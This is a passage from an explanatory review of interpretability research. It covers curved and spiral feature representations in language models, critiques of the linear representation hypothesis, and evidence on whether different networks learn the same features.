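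They also moved activations between tasks. Inserting the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Inserting the activation from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Across such tests, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

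The addition also involves circles, but their periods are numbers such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4 and 14 share a point. In layer 18, the addition depends mostly on 28 MLP neurons. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. These results are compatible with the earlier interventions, because the model can use the circle of months to identify the month in the question even if it then calculates by other means.

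Positions between the days on the circle are also probably meaningless. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

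Gupta and colleagues then steered the activation halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a change of the same size along a time-of-day direction outside the circle moved it by one to two hours. Moving the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer changed the output in steps, with little effect near each day and rapid change in between. They conclude that the model has seven states arranged in a circle. They tested only days of the week, which are discrete, so a continuous feature such as colour might behave differently.

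### Spirals and a curve that counts

Numbers have an order as well as repeating last digits, and a spiral can represent both. Lee and colleagues list work by Kantamneni and Tegmark that found spirals for the numbers used in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. A simple spiral places the number n at

(n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)).

The numbers 13 and 23 then share a position on the circle but differ along the first axis. A linear probe that reads only the first coordinate recovers n perfectly, even though the points do not lie on a line. The accurate probes for latitude and dates in Llama 2 therefore show that those quantities can be read from a single direction, but not what shape their representations have.

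The most detailed example of this is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026, first published in October 2025). The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed maximum width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains and whether the next word will fit.

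A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. They suggest the curve twists because giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions, while a single straight line would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

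Ablating these six dimensions substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the position on the curve with the average position for another character count changed whether the model broke the line. The model also has a curve for the maximum line width, and some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two line up when a certain number of characters remain. Unlike Llama with months, Claude does seem to calculate by rotating a curved representation.

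In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used a similar spiral for the character count in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model to make its internal shapes more regular, without training it on the correct answers. Its average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training. Applying the same approach to the number circles raised accuracy on questions about months, with gaps of up to 95 months, from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training.

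This is good evidence that the shapes are connected to the behaviour. However, copying only the tidier positions on the number circles into the original model raised accuracy to just 37.3%, so most of the improvement must have come from other effects of the training.

### Features without separate directions

Circles and spirals have their own flat region of activation space, but some representations do not. Lee and colleagues also cite work by Csordás and colleagues showing that GRUs, a type of recurrent network, can store token positions in concentric layers, like those of an onion. The size of a contribution, rather than its direction, identifies the position.

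Garg and colleagues distinguish between adding features together linearly and making them linearly readable, and a network can do the first without the second. Suppose two tokens are each either +1 or −1, and a neuron stores the first plus a tenth of the second. Its four possible values are 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. The sign gives the first token, but the second is +1 for 1.1 and −0.9, and −1 for 0.9 and −1.1. No single threshold separates these pairs, so a linear probe can't read the second token. A network can still recover it by first subtracting the first token.

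A network also could not record order by simply adding one vector for each number in a sequence, because 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would give the same total. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks multiply a vector for the content by a vector for its position and add up the results. They replaced the internal states of small recurrent networks with states built this way, and the networks still produced the right sequence 99.97% of the time. For sentences in large language models, the formula explained more than 60% of the variation in the activations. The representation is still a sum of vectors, but each vector stands for a pair, such as "actor, as subject", instead of a separate concept.

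### Curve detectors as samples of one variable

Gurnee and colleagues, who found the character count curve, also found ten dictionary entries that respond to different ranges of the count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts two entries are active, and their relative strengths locate the count more precisely. Using the directions of these ten entries, the researchers could closely reconstruct the averages for all 150 counts.

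They compare these entries to the curve detectors in image classifiers, such as the ten in InceptionV1. If two neighbouring detectors respond most strongly to curves at 0 and 36 degrees, and both respond equally to a given curve, that curve is probably at about 18 degrees. We can therefore understand the ten neurons as ten features or as ten samples of one continuous feature, orientation.

On the second view, the additional curve detectors that Gorton found with sparse autoencoders are further samples of the same variable, not new features.

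### When linear structure appears

Some relations between words have a simple linear form and others do not. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work Lee and colleagues describe, tested whether one formula could turn the activation for a subject into the activation for a related object:

object = W × subject + b,

where W is a table of weights and b is a vector, both fixed for the relation. If W leaves the subject unchanged, this is the word-vector arithmetic in which a capital is its country plus a constant step.

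In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, the formula tended to work for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. An earlier study had found that models can recall both kinds of fact well, so the formula can fail even for facts that the model recalls correctly. Frequency helps predict when the formula will work, but nobody has yet established that it causes the linear structure.

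Another explanation, from *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), is that the standard way of training a model to predict the next token favours linear structure. Like the proofs by Park and colleagues, this argument applies to the last layer. But experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

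### What would make the hypothesis testable?

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with claims about one precisely defined feature in a particular model, layer and dataset. Each claim would also specify the maximum error allowed when reading the feature linearly, and whether the claim covers only reading the feature or also the model's use of it. The Othello results show why the definition matters, because linear probes on the same activations were poor for "black" but excellent for "mine".

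Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim must also specify which representations count as the same. For example, the output directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Doubling the first coordinate of every output vector and halving the first coordinate of the model's state leaves the model's predictions unchanged. A state of (3, 1) becomes (1.5, 1), and its dot product with the first direction is still 4. But the directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are no longer at right angles and have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

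If these two versions count as the same representation, then it is still a fact about that representation that gender is a direction, but not that gender and language are at right angles. A plane also stays a plane when stretched this way, but a circle may become an ellipse. Yao and colleagues found that studies often change their assumptions midway. One well-known study of refusal added a vector whose length mattered, then ablated the same vector using only its direction, and treated both results as evidence for a single refusal direction.

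### Right angles by chance

Park and colleagues were aware that angles depend on the choice of coordinates. They chose a way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, that should put independent concepts at right angles:

⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀ Σ⁻¹ g′,

where Σ describes how the output vectors vary across the vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, directions for independent concepts did come out nearly perpendicular. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to categories such as "animal" and found that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is roughly perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

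*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same patterns appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d, or about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, so they are nearly at right angles. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ can also push unrelated vectors towards right angles.

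Comparing "mammal" with a random vector r instead of "animal" does not solve this. The vector for "mammal" is nearly perpendicular to r, so the dot product of (mammal − r) with r is about −‖r‖², which cannot be close to zero. The control would fail even if the model had learned nothing about animals.

The objection makes right angles much weaker evidence, but it doesn't weaken the case for shared directions. If random directions are almost always perpendicular, a high cosine similarity between the steps for many different word pairs is hard to explain by chance.

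### Reading a curve with linear tools

Defenders of linear methods can reply that a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. This argument works well for detection. In the table of weekdays, a detector that projects onto Tuesday's direction and fires above 0.8 picks out only Tuesday, even though seven such detectors share just two dimensions.

Changing a curved feature is harder. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Tuesday gives (0.25, 1.56), which is well outside the circle, although Wednesday is still the nearest day by angle. Adding the step again and again never turns the activation past 116 degrees, so it never reaches Thursday at 154 degrees. Moving each day to the next requires a rotation, which no fixed steering vector can provide. Some of the unreliable steering that Braun reported might have a similar cause, though Braun did not look for curves.

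Describing a curve with separate directions also makes explanations longer. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax", because describing the line-breaking task with dictionary entries takes many small parts, which the geometric account combines into a few curves. But they could give the geometric account only because they knew which quantity to plot. They first tried to work without the dictionary entries and made little progress, because they trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width.

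## Do different networks learn the same features?

Researchers have found that both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and that several image classifiers contain curve detectors. If most features recur across networks, what researchers learn about one network will help them understand the next. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could consult for any new model. If few features recur, researchers would have to start again with each network, and would do better to concentrate on a few important networks.

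### What "the same" can mean

Universality is the claim that different networks learn corresponding features. In its loosest version, the same kind of feature recurs. For example, two networks might both have curve detectors. Researchers test this by inspecting each network with the same visualisations, photographs and drawn images.

A stricter version is that individual neurons match one to one. To test it, researchers run both networks on the same inputs and calculate, for each pair of neurons,

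correlation = average of (a − mean of a)(b − mean of b) / (spread of a × spread of b),

where a and b are the two neurons' activations on an input and the spread is the standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means that the activations rise and fall together perfectly, even if one neuron's are always ten times as large.

Universality can also refer to whole activation spaces, meaning that inputs close together in one network are also close together in another. Researchers test this with similarity indices, which compare the two networks' distances or dot products between many pairs of inputs.

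Two networks can have the same geometry without any matching neurons. Suppose network A has 100 neurons with independent activations of equal spread, and each neuron in network B is a weighted sum of all 100, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. With suitable signs, B is a rotated version of A, so the distance between any two inputs is the same in both. But no neuron in B has a correlation above 0.1 with any neuron in A.

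All these comparisons need a chance baseline, because the best match among thousands of candidates will look fairly good by luck. One baseline shuffles the inputs, pairing one network's activation on a sentence with the other's activation on a different sentence. Another uses untrained networks, which shows how much similarity comes from the architecture alone. A third randomly rotates the activations of one network's layer, which shows how well neurons would match if they were no different from other directions in the layer.

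### Features found by inspection

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 and similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In all four classifiers, these neurons are between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. Their preferred angles differ somewhat between networks, but each network's detectors together cover all 360 degrees.

The researchers also compared how networks build these detectors. In AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and a version of InceptionV3, the weights again split into one mixture of neurons for fine texture and one for coarse texture, arranged almost as mirror images. This is better evidence of a shared feature than similar-looking visualisations, because detectors that only happened to look alike would probably be built differently.

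All these networks learned from ImageNet, but the researchers also found three candidate detectors in an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, and report that a couple of simple features form in networks trained on places. Later researchers found curve latents in a vision transformer, which suggests that curve detection does not depend on a convolutional design.

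Olah and colleagues suspected that universality is true, but they warned against relying on correlation as evidence, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector could be highly correlated on photographs while responding to different things. They wanted researchers to characterise several features closely, show that those exact features form in many networks, and then check that the same weights connect them. The work on high-low frequency detectors does some of this for one family of features.

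### Matching neurons in image networks

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four AlexNet networks on ImageNet, varying only the random seed. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. For each neuron in one network, they looked for the most highly correlated neuron in the same layer of another.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 |
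|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, while others had none, even though the networks had the same architecture and training data. A different measure of similarity, mutual information, produced mostly the same matches.

A neuron without a counterpart in another network may still correspond to a combination of neurons there. One network might use six neurons to represent variations among human faces while another uses five, which would leave at least one neuron without a counterpart. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons was enough for a good prediction, and in the second, an average of 2.5 predicted nearly as well as all of them. The method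 worked poorly in later layers, and the researchers did not fully understand why. They concluded that networks learn many of the same small subspaces but divide them among neurons differently.

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) compared a much more varied set of eight networks, including classifiers, networks trained without labels, CLIP and three image generators. The researchers produced 1,600 images with a generator, ran them through the other networks, and correlated neurons' activations across images and positions. They kept a pair of neurons only if each was among the other's five closest matches. Merging near-duplicates typically left about 50 shared concepts, such as contours, skin tone, heads and hands.

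The researchers also used the generators to test what matched neurons detect. One set could have been responding to hats or to the colour red, and images generated to activate it showed that it was the colour. They also adjusted a generator's input until its neurons had the same activations as their partners in another network. When the target was a picture of a dog, a generator trained on cats produced a cat in the same pose, so the matched neurons share enough information to control a generated image.

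Researchers also compare networks by model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a small trained layer in between. Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on places still worked well when joined, and that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Unlike correlation, stitching tests whether the second network can use the first one's activations. But the connecting layer can rotate the activations, so stitching can succeed even if individual neurons don't match.

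### Matching neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron they calculated

excess correlation = best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a rotated one,

averaged over the four other copies. The rotated neurons come from a random mixture of each layer. If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 and its best rotated match has one of 0.2, the excess is 0.6. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, while acknowledging that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

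Only about 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) met this standard. The share was similar in Pythia 160M, but 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Neurons with a close match in one copy usually had about as close a match in the others, and the matches tended to be at a similar depth.

The universal neurons were mostly easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular letter, medical text or position in the text, and one responds when the previous token contains a comma. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing. By contrast, the values feeding into the other neurons typically followed a bell curve.

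*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models during training. Universal neurons appeared early, and over 80% of them were still universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly increased the models' loss. Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, which may explain some of this effect.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for matches between different families of models, such as Pythia and OPT, at sizes of up to 30 billion parameters. They counted a pair if each neuron was the other's closest match, with no minimum correlation, so their counts are not comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' percentages. In both language and vision models, the counts closely followed

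matched neurons = c × (number of neurons)^α,

where c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models had from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold range. If α is 0.6, a 50-fold increase in neurons gives about ten times as many matches, so the matched share falls to about a fifth of its original value.

Some pairs will be each other's closest match even in unrelated networks, so the match counts need baselines. Untrained networks produced few matches, and their number did not grow steadily with size. In trained networks, the number of matches no longer grew with size when the researchers disrupted the pairing of inputs.

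Dravid and colleagues found that matched neurons also became more selective in larger models, while unmatched neurons did not. They suggest this is because a network gives the most important features their own neurons and stores the others in superposition, mixed in ways that differ between networks. A larger network can separate more features, but the number of mixed features grows faster. This explanation assumes a lot of superposition, which Cammarata disputes, but the counts don't depend on that assumption.

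In one test of selectivity, the researchers used a matched neuron that responds to JavaScript to pick out JavaScript functions from code in several languages. It scored 0.98, where 1 means finding all the JavaScript and nothing else. An unmatched neuron that also responds to JavaScript scored 0.09, hardly better than the 0.06 for random selection. The test compared only one pair of neurons, but it suggests that looking for matches could help researchers find neurons with reliable labels.

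### Shared dictionaries and shared languages

Comparing networks neuron by neuron misses any feature that a network spreads over several neurons. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead trains one dictionary for several networks at once, with a shared set of latents and a separate decoder to reconstruct each network's activations. A latent that helps reconstruct all the networks' activations is a candidate for a universal feature, even if no single neuron corresponds to it.

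Training a shared dictionary on several networks favours latents that work for all of them, so the dictionary is better at finding common features than at measuring how common they are. Retraining an autoencoder on the same network can change many of its latents, so a failure to match latents from two networks is weak evidence that the networks differ, unless the match is worse than between two autoencoders trained on the same network.

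A single network can use the same direction for a topic in many languages, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude. In 2022, Moschella and colleagues showed that separate networks trained on different languages can also arrange texts in similar ways. They described each text by its similarity to a set of reference texts instead of by its coordinates. An encoder trained on English then worked with a decoder trained on French, without any further training to connect them. This doesn't show that the two networks use the same neurons, because rotating a network's activations leaves these similarities unchanged.

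### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever type of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, a photograph of a running dog and the sentence "a dog is running" are two shadows of the same event, and better networks recover more of the event itself.

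Their main measure asks whether two networks agree about which inputs are similar. For each input, it finds the k nearest neighbours in each network's activation space and calculates

agreement = neighbours that appear in both sets ÷ k.

If k is 10 and the two networks share three neighbours, the agreement is 0.3. With 1,024 inputs, the agreement expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers used captioned images from Wikipedia and checked whether images that are neighbours in one model have captions that are neighbours in the other.

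Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision models, although neither had been trained on the other's type of data. Huh and colleagues suggested that there are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do a few, and that larger networks are more likely to find the same good solution. They acknowledged that some information exists in only one type of data; touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

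### What remains after correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity indices rise with model size even when the networks' representations are unrelated. One is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which takes the dot products between all pairs of inputs in each network and compares the two resulting tables. With only 1,024 inputs and several thousand dimensions, the vectors for unrelated inputs tend to be nearly at right angles. Each vector then has a large dot product with itself and small ones with the rest, so the tables look alike even if the networks have nothing in common.

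Depth causes a similar problem, because researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models offer 144 chances of a high score, while two 48-layer models offer 2,304.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, recalculated the best score each time, and found the threshold that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

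(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the score is below the threshold. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a larger one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52. Both have a corrected score of 0.17, so the larger model's apparent advantage was due to chance.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbour similarity and ability stayed near 0.85. As the language models' ability increased, the paired models became more similar in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local relationships, and found little evidence that they converge on the same overall geometry. They consider this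 a refinement of the original hypothesis.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question even the local agreement. When they increased the number of image-caption pairs to search from 1,024 to 15 million, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may just be another vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same model of car.

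Agreement between two models trained on the same type of data stayed stable as the collection grew, so the fall in agreement between vision and language models is probably not just due to a larger collection making the test stricter. Vision and language models did continue to agree when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, which is about 10 items out of 1,024 but 150,000 out of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the items within them differently. If they are right, the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction is fairly coarse.

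The trend toward more agreement in more capable models also weakened, as more recent language models did not agree more with vision models as they improved. Richer captions did not produce detailed agreement. Koepke and colleagues also cite work from 2025 showing that agreement depends on how much information the two types of data share, and that networks can behave alike even when their representations differ.

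Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the remaining similarity between networks. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and nearest-neighbour measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so differences between their results may not reflect a difference between local and global structure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the networks are supposed to converge to.

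### Comparison with brains

Both image classifiers and animals' visual systems have Gabor-like edge detectors and curve detectors. In one study of area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex, researchers searched for images that excite a neuron, much as in feature visualisation. One of the most effective images was a circular shape with lines pointing outwards. These lines resemble the short perpendicular lines that curve detectors in classifiers also respond to. The resemblance is suggestive, but the evidence comes from a single neuron.

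High-low frequency detectors could provide a better test, because researchers found them in artificial networks first. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that some neuroscientists thought these detectors might later be found in animals, and argued that a successful prediction of this kind would be extremely strong evidence for universality. A match to an already known cell is weaker evidence, because people can search a network's many neurons for one that resembles it.

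Comparisons with brains are less direct than those between networks. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network on millions of inputs and read the weights between them, while recordings from an animal cover only some of its neurons and do not reveal the full circuit. Much of the evidence that Huh and colleagues cite for similarity to brains concerns whole patterns of activity, or people's judgements of which images look alike. These similarities could exist even if no artificial neuron corresponded to a biological one. They also cite work showing that a network's training data strongly affects how closely it resembles the brain.

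### Does recurrence show that a feature reflects reality?

Networks might learn the same feature because it is a useful description of the world, or because their training data share a bias. Six of the eight models in *Rosetta Neurons* were trained on ImageNet. Because ImageNet includes so many dog breeds, networks trained on it might all have detailed detectors for dogs' heads, which would reflect the choice of categories more than how common dogs are.

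A second dataset helps, but it may have the same bias. Photographers often focus on a subject and leave the background blurred, so a contrast between fine and coarse texture is a good sign of an object's edge. Photographs of places could have this property too. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* suggests that a network trained on an artificial dataset might not develop the detectors at all. Training a network on images in which everything is equally sharp would directly test whether the detectors depend on blur.

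Training data and objectives also appear to affect how similar networks become. In Huh and colleagues' study, CLIP's representations were more similar to those of language models than other vision models' representations were, as expected, since CLIP was trained on captions. Further training on ImageNet's categories reduced this similarity.

Networks might also learn the same features because they have similar architectures. Few neurons match in untrained networks, so architecture alone does not explain the matches, but similar architectures and training algorithms might still lead networks to similar solutions. The strongest evidence against this explanation is that features also match between quite different designs, such as convolutional classifiers, transformers and image generators. However, these comparisons tend to find a limited set of shared concepts, and Li and colleagues found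 many unmatched neurons even between networks that differed only in their random seed.

Selective reporting can make features seem to recur across networks more often than they do. Researchers have mostly searched other networks for features they already knew, and failed searches are less likely to be published. Studies that compare all the neurons in a layer avoid this problem, and they find much less one-to-one matching than the examples suggest. Results also depend on the similarity index. Huh and colleagues saw only a weak trend toward alignment with CKA and based their main results on a nearest-neighbour measure.

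Even if two networks respond identically to every input, that would not settle what a shared feature represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the disjunction problem from philosophy. If a neuron responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk, it might represent dogs and sometimes respond to foxes by mistake, or it might correctly represent "dog or fox at dusk". Finding the same responses in a second network would not show which interpretation is right. The paper suggests examining how networks use their representations in tasks, which would require interventions as well as comparisons of activity.
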